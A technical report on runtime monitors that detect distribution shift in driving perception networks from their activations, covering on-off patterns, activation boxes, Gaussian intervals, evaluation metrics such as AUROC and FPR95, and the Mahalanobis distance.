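# Detecting whole-frame distribution shift from neural network activations in driving perception

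## What whole-frame shift is and what a monitor measures

A driving perception network is a neural network that turns a vehicle's sensor data into a description of the road. An object detector returns boxes around cars, pedestrians and signs, and a segmenter gives every pixel a class, such as road or sky. Both are trained on a finite set of labelled *frames*, where a frame is one whole camera image or one whole lidar scan (a lidar measures distances with laser pulses). Both return an output for any input in the right format, even one that resembles nothing in the training data. A *shift monitor* is a second component that runs beside the network, scores how much each incoming frame differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit.

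Conventional runtime monitoring compares the measured state of a system with a specification. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that, for perception, the true state of the road is unknown during the drive. A monitor therefore has to check the network indirectly. It can compare the output with another sensor, physical knowledge or previous frames, or it can test whether the network's activations resemble those produced by the training data.

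### From a frame to a feature vector

The network receives a colour image of a street as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. It is a chain of functions called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer consists of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function, often the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's output for a given frame is its *activation*. Training fixes the weights, so afterwards the activations vary only with the frame.

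Most image networks group their neurons into channels. A convolutional channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, and its activations form a coarse map with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The encoder, or backbone, turns the image into a stack of these maps, which the decoder, or head, then turns into bounding boxes or pixel classes. Many lidar networks first sort the laser points into a grid, then work in much the same way.

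The stack is too large to compare directly with thousands of training images, so monitors usually condense it. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, average each channel over all positions of its map. If Z(c, i, j) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j of an H × W map, the summary for that channel is

v(c) = (1 / HW) · Σ Z(c, i, j), summed over all i and j.

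The list of these averages, one per channel, is the frame's *feature vector*. The leading image encoders compared in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) summarise an image in only 512 to 1,536 numbers.

Averaging throws position away, and this matters for what a monitor can notice. Suppose an unfamiliar object changes a channel's activation by an amount d over 1% of the map. The average moves by d/100. Fog that changes the activation by d everywhere moves it by the full d. Pooled feature vectors therefore favour changes that cover the whole frame. (The effect is softer in practice, because neurons in deep layers draw on large areas of the image and an object's influence spreads well beyond its outline.)

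### Covariate and semantic shift

The training data are pairs of a frame x and its correct label y, drawn from some distribution. *Distribution shift* means that the frames on the road come from a different distribution. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the standard example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. Fog also causes covariate shift. Dirt on the lens or a replacement camera with different optics and colour processing can cause it too, even though the street has not changed.

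A *semantic shift* introduces kinds of content that the training data lacked, such as an animal or a type of vehicle for which the network has no class. Usage of the term varies. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) call new classes "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known classes that look unfamiliar, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the detector was trained only on summer clothes. This report uses the term in the wider sense, which includes new classes.

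Driving in a new country mixes semantic and covariate shift. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that leaves the Channel Tunnel and meets traffic on the left. Streets in a distant country differ in light, road surface, vehicles and signs at once. Keser and colleagues count the Indian Driving Dataset as a combined semantic and covariate shift from German streets, while Schmidt and colleagues count it as covariate shift alone. Both choices are defensible, so the label "covariate" in a results table depends partly on a decision by whoever built the test.

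Whether a frame is shifted also depends on the training set. Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, trained the same detector on several mixtures of road images, ranging from 40,000 daytime images and no night images to 20,000 of each. Night is a shift from the first mixture but not from the last. Schmidt and colleagues conclude more generally that a condition stops being a corner case once the training set includes it. They note that an earlier catalogue lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale operate only in traffic jams.

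The training distribution has no clear boundary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a small ten-class photo collection in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fall from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in that series marks the step at which the images leave the distribution. They add that only the training images themselves are indisputably in-distribution. The labels *in-distribution* (ID) and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) therefore always depend on how a test defines them. Researchers usually treat held-out images from the training collection as ID and some other collection, or an altered copy, as OOD.

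### Outside the training data, or outside the design domain

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions that a driving system's maker specifies for its operation, such as region, road type, weather, light and speed. Safety claims apply only within the ODD. The training data is supposed to match the ODD but often does not.

Suppose a maker specifies a car for German cities in dry and wet weather, and trains its segmenter on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street images that contains no adverse weather. A frame in heavy rain is inside the ODD but outside the training data. Suppose a second system may drive only on motorways but was trained on images that also include city streets. A frame from a city centre is outside that system's ODD but resembles its training images. A shift monitor should raise an alarm in the rain but will not raise one in the city centre,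 where a map lookup would have caught the violation.

Hodge and colleagues assign out-of-distribution (OOD) detection the task of detecting when a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). This works only to the extent that the training data cover the whole ODD and nothing outside it, which they may not. In Hodge and colleagues' own diagram, a rare European traffic sign that appears in very few training images lies inside the ODD of a European car but outside what its network has learned. Cheng and colleagues observe that manufacturers often specify the ODD incompletely and let the data set define it implicitly. In that case the ODD and the training data have the same boundary by default, and the monitor enforces the limits of the data collection, whether or not anyone intended them as a specification.

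### Strange objects and confident networks

Breitenstein and colleagues sort unusual driving situations into levels. Heavy snow at the roadside is a domain-level case, and a low sun that blinds the camera is a pixel-level case. Both affect much or all of the image, and whole-frame monitors are built to detect them. A bear in the middle of a residential street is an object-level case, because the light, houses and road are all ordinary. Methods from the separate field of anomaly segmentation find the bear and mark which pixels belong to it.

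Schmidt and colleagues turn this into a working rule that treats covariate shift as global and semantic shift as local, and they use a separate detector for each. They call the whole-image task "Global OOD Detection" and acknowledge that the rule is a simplification. For example, a leaf on the windshield is a covariate shift in one spot, and a foreign city full of unfamiliar vehicles is a semantic shift across the frame. Both detectors also miss some dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked trailer, because each individual frame may look like the training data.

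Low confidence in a network's output is not a reliable substitute for monitoring its activations. A classifier's last step, the softmax, converts its raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one across the known classes. It compares those classes with each other and has no entry for "none of these", so confidence can be high even when the input belongs to no known class. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing; about 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1. Confidence can also be low without any shift, as when a network gives similar probabilities to pedestrian and cyclist for a distant figure on a familiar street.

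### The common form of a monitor

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they read the network's input, internal layers or output. Activation monitors read internal layers, either in the driving network or in a companion network that receives the same frame. Nearly all activation monitors work the same way. Engineers first fit a *model of normal* to a *signal*, usually the feature vector, from the training frames. At runtime, the monitor computes a *score* for how badly the new frame's signal fits the model and raises an *alarm* if the score exceeds a *threshold*.

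About the smallest working example is one that Keser and colleagues include for its speed. Average the feature vectors of all training images into a single mean vector; that is the whole model of normal. For a new frame, compute the cosine of the angle between its vector and the mean. A low cosine signals an unusual frame, and the cost per frame does not grow with the size of the training set. (Many papers, theirs among them, define the score so that high means normal. In what follows a high score means unusual.)

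Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Shifted frame** | correct alarm | missed shift |
| **Normal frame** | false alarm | correct silence |

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal frames that trigger an alarm, and the *miss rate* is the share of shifted frames that do not. For a fixed score, raising the threshold can only lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate. False alarms reduce availability because the car slows down or hands over control unnecessarily. Missed shifts reduce protection, though the network may still handle a shifted frame correctly. A manufacturer that has examples of the shifts the car will encounter can weigh the two errors directly. Without such examples, it can still use normal frames to set the threshold at a tolerable false-alarm rate, but it must accept whatever miss rate results.

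### AUROC and FPR95

Because the threshold is adjustable, papers mostly report measures that do not depend on a particular threshold. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen shifted frame a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In one test on road images, a network's own uncertainty detected shift worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. Schmidt and colleagues took Cityscapes as normal and fitted a density model to the pooled activations of a segmenter called U3HS, which gave an AUROC of 0.998 on the Indian images. The same segmenter's own uncertainty, averaged over all pixels, scored 0.095, because the network was usually *less* uncertain on Indian streets than on the German ones it had trained on. Flipping the sign would not solve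 the problem, because the direction can vary between datasets, and a second segmenter, P2F, scored 0.70 with averaged uncertainty on the Indian images but 0.185 on another road collection, A2D2. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the poor results to the averaging and to uncertainty estimates that suit small unknown objects better than global changes.

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no one would use in a car, while *FPR95* measures it at one. Keser and colleagues set that threshold so that 95% of normal frames pass, and they define FPR95 as the share of shifted frames that also pass. With 1,000 normal and 1,000 shifted frames, 950 normal frames pass and the other 50 are false alarms. If 300 shifted frames also pass, FPR95 is 0.30.

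Equal AUROC does not guarantee equal FPR95. In the study by Keser and colleagues, one encoder had an AUROC of 0.94 on each of two sets of street images with unfamiliar objects, one real and one synthetic. Its FPR95 was 0.23 on the real set and 0.53 on the synthetic set, so at the same false-alarm rate it missed more than twice the share of shifted frames in the synthetic set.

In this convention "positive" means normal, so the false positive rate is the share of shifted frames that the monitor misses. The false-alarm rate is instead fixed at 5% by definition, which for a camera at ten frames a second averages one false alarm every two seconds. Other authors reverse the roles. Guérin and colleagues call it a false positive when a monitor rejects a valid input, and Hodge and colleagues recommend stating a false positive rate at a given true positive rate "for OOD detection", with the shifted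 frame as the positive case. FPR95 then means the false-alarm rate when the monitor catches 95% of shifted frames. The two versions agree when the value is exactly 5%. Otherwise, calculating one from the other requires the full ROC curve.

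## Recording which activations occurred in training

The most literal way to model normal activations is to record the ones that the training images produce. After training, engineers run these images through the network again and store the activations at one layer. A plain list of these vectors would trigger an alarm on almost every new image, because activations are real numbers and rarely repeat exactly. Each method in this family therefore uses a larger set that contains the list, and raises an alarm when a new input produces activations outside that set. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, call such a set an *abstraction*. The methods differ mainly in the shape of the set. Researchers developed most of them for classifiers, which give one label to each image, and later adapted them to street scenes.

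### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduce each ReLU neuron to one bit, which is 1 if the neuron's activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. A layer of 40 neurons thus yields a 40-bit *on-off pattern*. For each class, they store the set of patterns from all training images that the network correctly assigned to that class. At runtime, the monitor checks whether a new image's pattern is in the set for the class the network predicts.

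The set of recorded patterns is too small on its own, so the method adds every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a recorded one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose a layer of three neurons produced only the pattern 001 in training. With γ = 0, the set is {001}. With γ = 1, it also contains 101, 011 and 000, each of which differs from 001 in one bit. With γ = 2, it contains everything except 110, and with γ = 3, it contains all eight patterns, so no input can raise an alarm. In a 40-neuron layer, each recorded pattern has 820 neighbours within distance 2.

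A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores these patterns compactly. It is like a flow chart with one test per neuron and two arrows from each test, one for "off" and one for "on". Paths with identical remaining steps share a single copy of those steps. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds. Enlarging the set also takes little computation. Deleting the test on the first neuron turns 001 into "–01", where the dash accepts either value. Doing this separately for each neuron and taking the union of the results gives the set for γ = 1.

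The method's weakness is that it becomes impractical for wide layers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka put the limit at around 200 neurons. In wider layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the class score, as measured by the derivative of the score with respect to each neuron, and let the others take any value.

They tested the method on two small networks. The first recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and they monitored 40 of its neurons. The last column below is the share of images flagged, multiplied by the share of those images that were misclassified, then divided by 1.19%.

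| γ | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Raising γ from 0 to 2 makes each alarm three times as likely to indicate an error, but it reduces the number of errors caught from 82 to 19, out of 119 in 10,000 images. The paper stresses that the monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time at γ = 2, but this is also why it misses most of the errors.

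The second network classified German traffic signs. The authors built a monitor for the stop sign only and watched a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. It flagged 32.92% of images at γ = 0 and 4.58% at γ = 3, and the share of errors among flagged images rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. (The table does not support the same calculation of errors caught, because at γ = 0 the flagged errors would exceed the error rate stated for the network.)

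These were early results on small networks, and both tests measured how well unseen patterns coincide with mistakes on ordinary validation images, with no shifted data. The paper notes in a footnote that the 31.66% carries over to operation only if the distribution has not changed. It also proposes counting how often unseen patterns appear during operation and treating a rise as a sign that the network needs new data, which suits whole-frame shift better. A single alarm may mean little, but a rise from the normal 0.6% of inputs flagged to 5% shows that something has changed.

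### Ranges and boxes

An on-off bit discards how strongly a neuron responds. The obvious alternative is to record each neuron's smallest and largest activation over the training set. For neuron i, the monitor stores the interval

[mᵢ, Mᵢ] = [smallest training value − δ, largest training value + δ],

where δ is a small margin, and it raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its interval. Geometrically, the stored set is a box with one dimension per neuron.

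Two groups developed this idea independently at about the same time, according to a 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues. One group wanted to use it for formal verification. Proving that a large network never returns an unsafe output for any possible image is infeasible, partly because nobody can specify which pixel grids count as images of a road. It is easier to treat the box at layer l as the set of possible inputs to the remaining layers and prove that no vector in the box leads to an unsafe output. If the proof succeeds, the network is safe on every frame for which the monitor raises no alarm.

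A single box is often too large. If two neurons are either both weak or both strong in training, the box around those points also contains the corners where one is weak and the other strong, although no training image landed there. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, therefore build several boxes per class. They collect the activation vectors of correctly classified training images, group them with k-means clustering (which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres), and draw the tightest box around each cluster. They increase k until another cluster brings too little improvement. At runtime, the monitor accepts the predicted class if the new vector lies in any of that class's boxes.

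The paper's toy example has two neurons and two classes. The activation vectors of one class fill the box [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39], and those of the other fill [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51]. A single box around both classes would be [0, 0.52] × [0.27, 0.51], about seven times the combined area of the two small boxes. Nearly all of the added area contains no training data, and the monitor would accept any input whose activations fell there.

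A box over d neurons takes 2d numbers to store and at most 2d comparisons to check, regardless of the size of the training set. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds with boxes on four layers, while the on-off monitor took 17 seconds with one layer. When they tried to build the on-off monitor on all 84 neurons of a larger network, it exhausted 8 GB of memory. They also tried octagons, which fit the data more tightly by adding diagonal limits for every pair of neurons. With one layer, octagons took 121 seconds and performed worse than boxes did with four. Because the number of layers also differed, this comparison is better evidence about computation time than about the effect of shape on detection. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, considered zonotopes and general polyhedra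 and also chose boxes, because a runtime monitor has to store, build, query and resize its set efficiently.

To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treated the remaining classes as novel. This is semantic shift in images of single objects, which differs considerably from fog over a street. They could tune the monitor by enlarging the boxes. On MNIST with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging every box by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill out the boxes, so they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

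How many images would be enough? Suppose n training frames and one new frame come independently from the same distribution. Each of the n + 1 frames is equally likely to hold the largest value of a given neuron, so the new frame exceeds the recorded maximum with probability 1/(n + 1), and it falls below the recorded minimum with the same probability. (Ties, for example at zero, only lower these numbers.) With d neurons and no extra margin, the expected number of neurons out of range on a perfectly normal frame is therefore at most

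2d / (n + 1).

With 512 channel averages and 3,000 training frames, a normal frame has an average of 0.34 out-of-range values. If these all fell on different frames, a third of normal frames would trigger an alarm. The actual rate is lower because correlated neurons tend to leave their ranges together, but a strict box still needs a very large record or a generous margin to avoid frequent false alarms. The problem is worse with video because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 3,000 of them are equivalent to far fewer than 3,000 independent frames.

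### A record that allows for small perturbations

False alarms of this kind led to the next refinement. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) tested activation monitors on a laboratory race track and found that small changes, such as differences in light at different times of day, could trigger them. Adding validation data to the recorded set did not solve the problem. His solution is to record, for each training image, all the activations that a slightly altered version of the image could have produced.

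The engineer first chooses the layer k to monitor, an earlier layer k_p where a hypothetical disturbance enters (layer 0 is the image itself), and the disturbance's maximum size Δ. The construction then processes each training image as follows.

1. Compute the activations at layer k_p and replace each value a by the interval [a − Δ, a + Δ].
2. Push the intervals through the following layers up to layer k. For the lower end of a weighted sum, take the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. For the upper end, do the reverse. Apply the ReLU to both ends.
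3. The result is an interval [lⱼ, uⱼ] for each monitored neuron j, which contains every value that the neuron can take under the disturbance.
4. Add the intervals to the record. A min-max monitor lowers its minimum to lⱼ or raises its maximum to uⱼ where necessary. An on-off monitor with switching point cⱼ writes 1 if lⱼ > cⱼ, writes 0 if uⱼ ≤ cⱼ, and otherwise writes a dash for "don't care".

Suppose two inputs a = b = 1 can each vary by Δ = 0.1, and three monitored neurons have a switching point of zero. The first neuron computes 2a − b and has the interval [0.7, 1.3], so its bit is 1. The second computes a − b + 0.1 and has the interval [−0.1, 0.3], which the ReLU cuts to [0, 0.3]. The disturbance can switch this neuron on or off, so its bit is a dash. The third computes b − 2a, which stays negative, so its bit is 0. The recorded word is 1–0, which matches both 110 and 100. A dash adds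 no nodes to a BDD, because the diagram omits the test for that bit.

The runtime check does not change and takes no more computation. The construction guarantees that if the monitor raises an alarm on a new input, every training input differs from it by more than Δ in at least one activation at layer k_p. On the race track, robust monitors cut the false-alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while detection stayed roughly the same.

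The lemma is correct but narrower than it may appear. If k_p is the image itself, closeness means that no pixel has changed by more than Δ. Two photographs of the same street taken a second apart are not close in this sense once an edge has moved, so at pixel level the lemma covers little more than faint noise and slight changes in brightness. Choosing a later k_p relaxes this restriction, because deeper activations vary less with position, but then Δ no longer corresponds to anything an engineer can measure on the road.

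Interval propagation also makes the record coarser. It lets every neuron take its extreme value at once, even where no actual input produces that combination, so the intervals tend to grow with each layer. As they grow, more bits turn into dashes, and a single training image with 20 dashes admits about a million patterns. Cheng mentions tighter methods, such as zonotopes and star sets, but used plain intervals.

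Cheng also extends the record to two bits per neuron, which place the neuron's value in one of four intervals. With suitable interval limits, this encoding includes both the min-max and the on-off monitor as special cases. However, Hamming distance no longer has a physical meaning, because one changed bit can represent a small or large change in the neuron's value.

### What an alarm proves

Papers in this family claim a "sound" guarantee. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka contrast their "sure guarantee" with the probabilistic claims of statistical detectors and expect it to make certification easier. They argue that the stored set contains every recorded pattern, so any pattern reported as unseen was never recorded in training.

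An alarm from the 2018 monitor means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within γ bits of the new one. It does not prove that the output is wrong or that the frame comes from a different distribution, since normal frames also produce new patterns. On MNIST at γ = 2, the network had classified the digit correctly in 68% of alarms.

Henzinger and colleagues have a stronger proposition. If the boxes have converged, so that no further input from a known class could enlarge them, then an alarm proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class. However, no finite sample can show that the boxes have converged. To simulate convergence, the researchers added the test images of the known classes to the record. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because a monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes.

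The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence than an alarm. A vector can lie inside a box and still be far from every training vector, as in the empty corners described above. On-off patterns can also miss dimming, one of the most common shifts on the road. In a ReLU network whose neurons add no constant to their weighted sums, halving every pixel value halves every activation, so the dimmed frame has the same on-off pattern as the original. A min-max box can miss dimming too. If each monitored neuron was off for at least one training frame, the box extends down to zero for every neuron, so halving a vector inside the box keeps it inside. Most real networks do add constants, so the effect is not exact for them, but neither kind of record is well suited to detecting dimming.

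The absence of an alarm proves something only in the verification scheme. If a solver has shown that no activation vector in the box leads to an unsafe output, the network cannot produce that output while the monitor is silent. This guarantee covers only outputs that are unsafe regardless of what the scene contains. The verified property can still allow detection errors, such as missing a pedestrian or drawing a bounding box around one who isn't there.

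More fundamentally, soundness does not show that a monitor is useful, because any set that contains the training record is sound. This includes the set of all possible patterns, with which a monitor never raises an alarm, and the bare list of training vectors, with which it raises an alarm on practically every new frame. Cheng saw something close to the first case on the race track, where some monitors with a false-alarm rate of 0% raised few warnings of any kind. A set's usefulness depends on the monitor's false-alarm rate and miss rate on data that did not go into the set, and these are statistical quantities, as they are for any other detector.

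### Gaussian intervals

If the rates have to be measured anyway, there is less reason to require the set to contain every training vector. A range from minimum to maximum depends only on the two most extreme training images, so one unusual image can widen it permanently. *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 2021 monitor that allows some training vectors to fall outside the set. For each neuron, that monitor computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training activations and stores the interval [μ − kσ, μ + kσ], with k close to 2. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of them fall inside the interval.

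Even normal images now have many neurons out of range. If each of 100 independent neurons has a 95% chance of staying inside its interval, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The monitor therefore counts the neurons outside their intervals and raises an alarm only when the count is too high. A training image can now trigger an alarm, so the "sure guarantee" no longer holds, but the monitor gives a graded score that engineers can calibrate.

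In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues object to the Gaussian assumption and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with this inequality requires k ≈ 4.5, more than twice the usual width. Their criticism of the 95% figure is fair, but it matters less for the alarm, because the threshold on the count comes from held-out normal images, and an error in the assumed coverage shifts the counts for both those images and new ones.

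The more serious weakness is that using one interval per neuron creates a single box, with the same empty corners. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) cluster each class's activation vectors with k-means, as Henzinger and colleagues do, then compute Gaussian intervals within each cluster. For a new image, the monitor finds the nearest cluster centres and counts how many neurons have activations inside those clusters' intervals.

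They tested it on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on German traffic signs. The task was to flag images that the network misclassified, so they left out altered images that it still classified correctly. Every monitor had a threshold that accepted 90% of the correctly classified normal images. The table gives the share of misclassified images that triggered an alarm.

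| Wrongly classified images | CIFAR-10, no clusters | CIFAR-10, three clusters | Traffic signs, no clusters | Traffic signs, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 3.4% | 19.5% | 27.9% | 44.5% |
| Changed light | 9.1% | 24.6% | 46.3% | 65.5% |
| Changed contrast | 12.0% | 32.4% | 87.9% | 97.3% |

Clustering improves the score in every case. A monitor that raised alarms at random would score 10%, because it would flag misclassified images as often as correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10, the version without clusters mostly scores below that level, so it is usually less likely to flag a mistake than a correct answer. The original 2021 configuration, which reads a different layer, reached 10.8% for errors on unaltered images. With three clusters, the monitor scores about twice the random level but still misses almost four in five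 errors. Errors on traffic signs are much easier to detect.

The same paper found that a monitor can still work with far fewer neurons. Monitoring only the most influential 25% lowered the detection of unaltered errors on CIFAR-10 from 21.7% to 19.6%. Using fewer neurons would matter in a car, where the monitor shares a processor with the perception network.

### From one class to a whole frame

All the per-class monitors use a single predicted class to choose which set to check an input against. A street frame has no such class because it may contain a dozen cars, three pedestrians and a tram.

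Keeping a separate record for each class and checking a frame against the records of all the classes it contains fails, as Hashemi and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper on object detectors. A frame with a car and a pedestrian would contribute to both records, but the pedestrian may affect only a small fraction of the neurons, and a different fraction each time, depending on where the person stands. The "pedestrian" intervals would therefore mostly describe road, sky and buildings. For the YOLO family of detectors, which divide the image into grid cells, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest monitoring the proposals of each cell. That would produce alarms about individual objects rather than the whole frame.

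Hashemi and colleagues ignore class information and compute one interval per neuron over all training frames. They reason that street scenes share a general layout and that objects cause only local changes. The score is the fraction of monitored neurons whose activations fall outside their intervals. Like an averaged feature vector, this score responds more to changes across the whole frame than to a single odd object.

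The filter on training images also needs to be reconsidered for object detectors. Classifier monitors record activations only from correctly classified images. A detector that handles dozens of objects per frame will make at least one mistake on a large share of frames, so recording only error-free frames would discard much of the data.

They applied the method to PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes, and took the intervals from 500 training images. To set the threshold, they scored another 100 Cityscapes images for calibration and ranked each new frame's score among theirs. The monitor raises an alarm when no more than about 5% of the calibration images score at least as high as the new frame. Each test set had 100 images, and the figures below are for the last hidden layer.

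| Test images | Alarms out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, unaltered | 3 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, both strengths | 100 |
| Adversarial changes, weakest strength | 65 |
| KITTI | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 |

Every frame from the two other driving collections triggered an alarm, and almost no normal frame did. But KITTI, like Cityscapes, shows German streets, and the paper does not measure whether PolyYolo performs any worse on it. If the detector works well on KITTI, these are 100 false alarms for the driver. The collections also differ in their cameras, so the monitor may have responded to the camera rather than the street. In the paper's example image, noise of variance 0.02 already makes the detector miss many objects, though it still finds the large ones, yet at that level the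 monitor raised only four more alarms than on clean images. The test therefore shows that the monitor separates collections of images well, but it gives little reason to think that the alarms coincide with the detector's mistakes.

Dropping the classes also brings back the single large box. Clusters could replace the classes, with one group of intervals for motorways and another for narrow streets, for example. Two recent designs for convolutional networks, both developed for image classification, contain most of the parts needed. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) summarise each channel by its smallest value, its largest value, and the share of positions at which it is positive. They cluster the training images by those shares alone, which keeps the clustering manageable, and then draw boxes over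 all the summaries from several layers. An image's score is the number of limits it exceeds in its best-fitting box, so the monitor gives a graded result instead of a yes or no. They also divide the vectors of minima and maxima by their lengths. This often improves benchmark results, but it removes any change that scales all activations equally, so the blind spot for dimming remains.

The other design also keeps on-off patterns but stores them in an ordinary array instead of a BDD. Cheng and colleagues describe in their tutorial how Olber and colleagues (2023) pool each convolutional channel to its most important values, convert these to bits using a percentile threshold, and store every training pattern. A graphics processor then compares the new pattern with all of them in parallel and counts the differing bits. This avoids the BDD's width limit. Storage grows with the training set, but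 a million 512-bit patterns take up only 64 MB.

### Large networks and transformers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks that are small by current standards. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, raise difficulties because of their size and because many of their layers have no ReLU, so zero is no longer a natural threshold between on and off. Cheng's general construction already allows for other thresholds, because the constants cⱼ can take any value, such as each neuron's average over the training set.

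*Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool for extracting rules from neuron activations and reports a trial on a large vision transformer from the CLIP family. The tool fits a decision tree that predicts the model's behaviour from its activations, so it does not store a set in the sense of this section. The trial used 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks and read one layer, which gave 263,168 activations per image. If a plain box were built from all 5,173 pictures, then by the calculation for min-max ranges, a new picture of the same kind could be expected to have up to about 100 activations out of range, and a strict monitor could raise an alarm on nearly every picture. Averaging each of the 1,024 channels over the 257 positions in the sequence would lower that figure to 0.4 but, as usual, would lose information about position.

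## Distance and density in the driving network's feature space

A box has empty corners because it records only the range of each neuron. A probability distribution can also describe how neurons vary together. Engineers fit one to the feature vectors of the training frames, and the monitor scores a new frame by how improbable its vector is under that distribution.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The usual starting point is a Gaussian. From the feature vectors v₁, …, vₙ of n training frames, engineers compute a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix S:

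μ = (1/n) · Σ vᵢ  and  S = (1/n) · Σ (vᵢ − μ)(vᵢ − μ)ᵀ, summed over all i.

The diagonal of S holds each channel's variance, and the other entries record how pairs of channels vary together. The density of the fitted Gaussian at a new vector v is proportional to exp(−M²/2), where

M² = (v − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ).

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*. A larger M always means a lower density, so ranking frames from smallest to largest M is the same as ranking them from highest to lowest density. Multiplying by S⁻¹ expresses each deviation in units of the data's spread in that direction.

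Suppose one channel responds to bright sky and another to a bright road surface. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and because sun and cloud affect them together, their correlation is 0.9. For a frame with values a and b, the formula becomes

M² = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19.

The frame (2, 2) has M² = 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2, so M is about 2.1. The frame (2, −2) has M² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so M is about 8.9. Both are 2.8 from the mean in Euclidean distance, and a monitor that checks whether each feature is within two standard deviations of its mean accepts both. But the second frame has a bright sky over a dark road, a combination that the training data almost never contained, and the fitted density at (2, −2) is less than 10⁻¹⁶ of the density at (2, 2).

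### Class means with a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied this distance to image classifiers. They give each class c its own mean μ_c but use a single covariance S for all classes, computed from each training image's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

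min over c of (v − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (v − μ_c).

The shared covariance links this score to the softmax. If the features of every class follow a Gaussian with covariance S, and class c makes up a share π_c of the data, the log-probability of seeing v together with class c is, up to a constant,

vᵀS⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c − ½ vᵀS⁻¹v.

The first three terms form a linear function of v, like the raw scores that a classifier passes to its softmax. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the softmax makes the probabilities sum to one and does not affect softmax confidence. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, which grows fastest as v moves away from all the classes.

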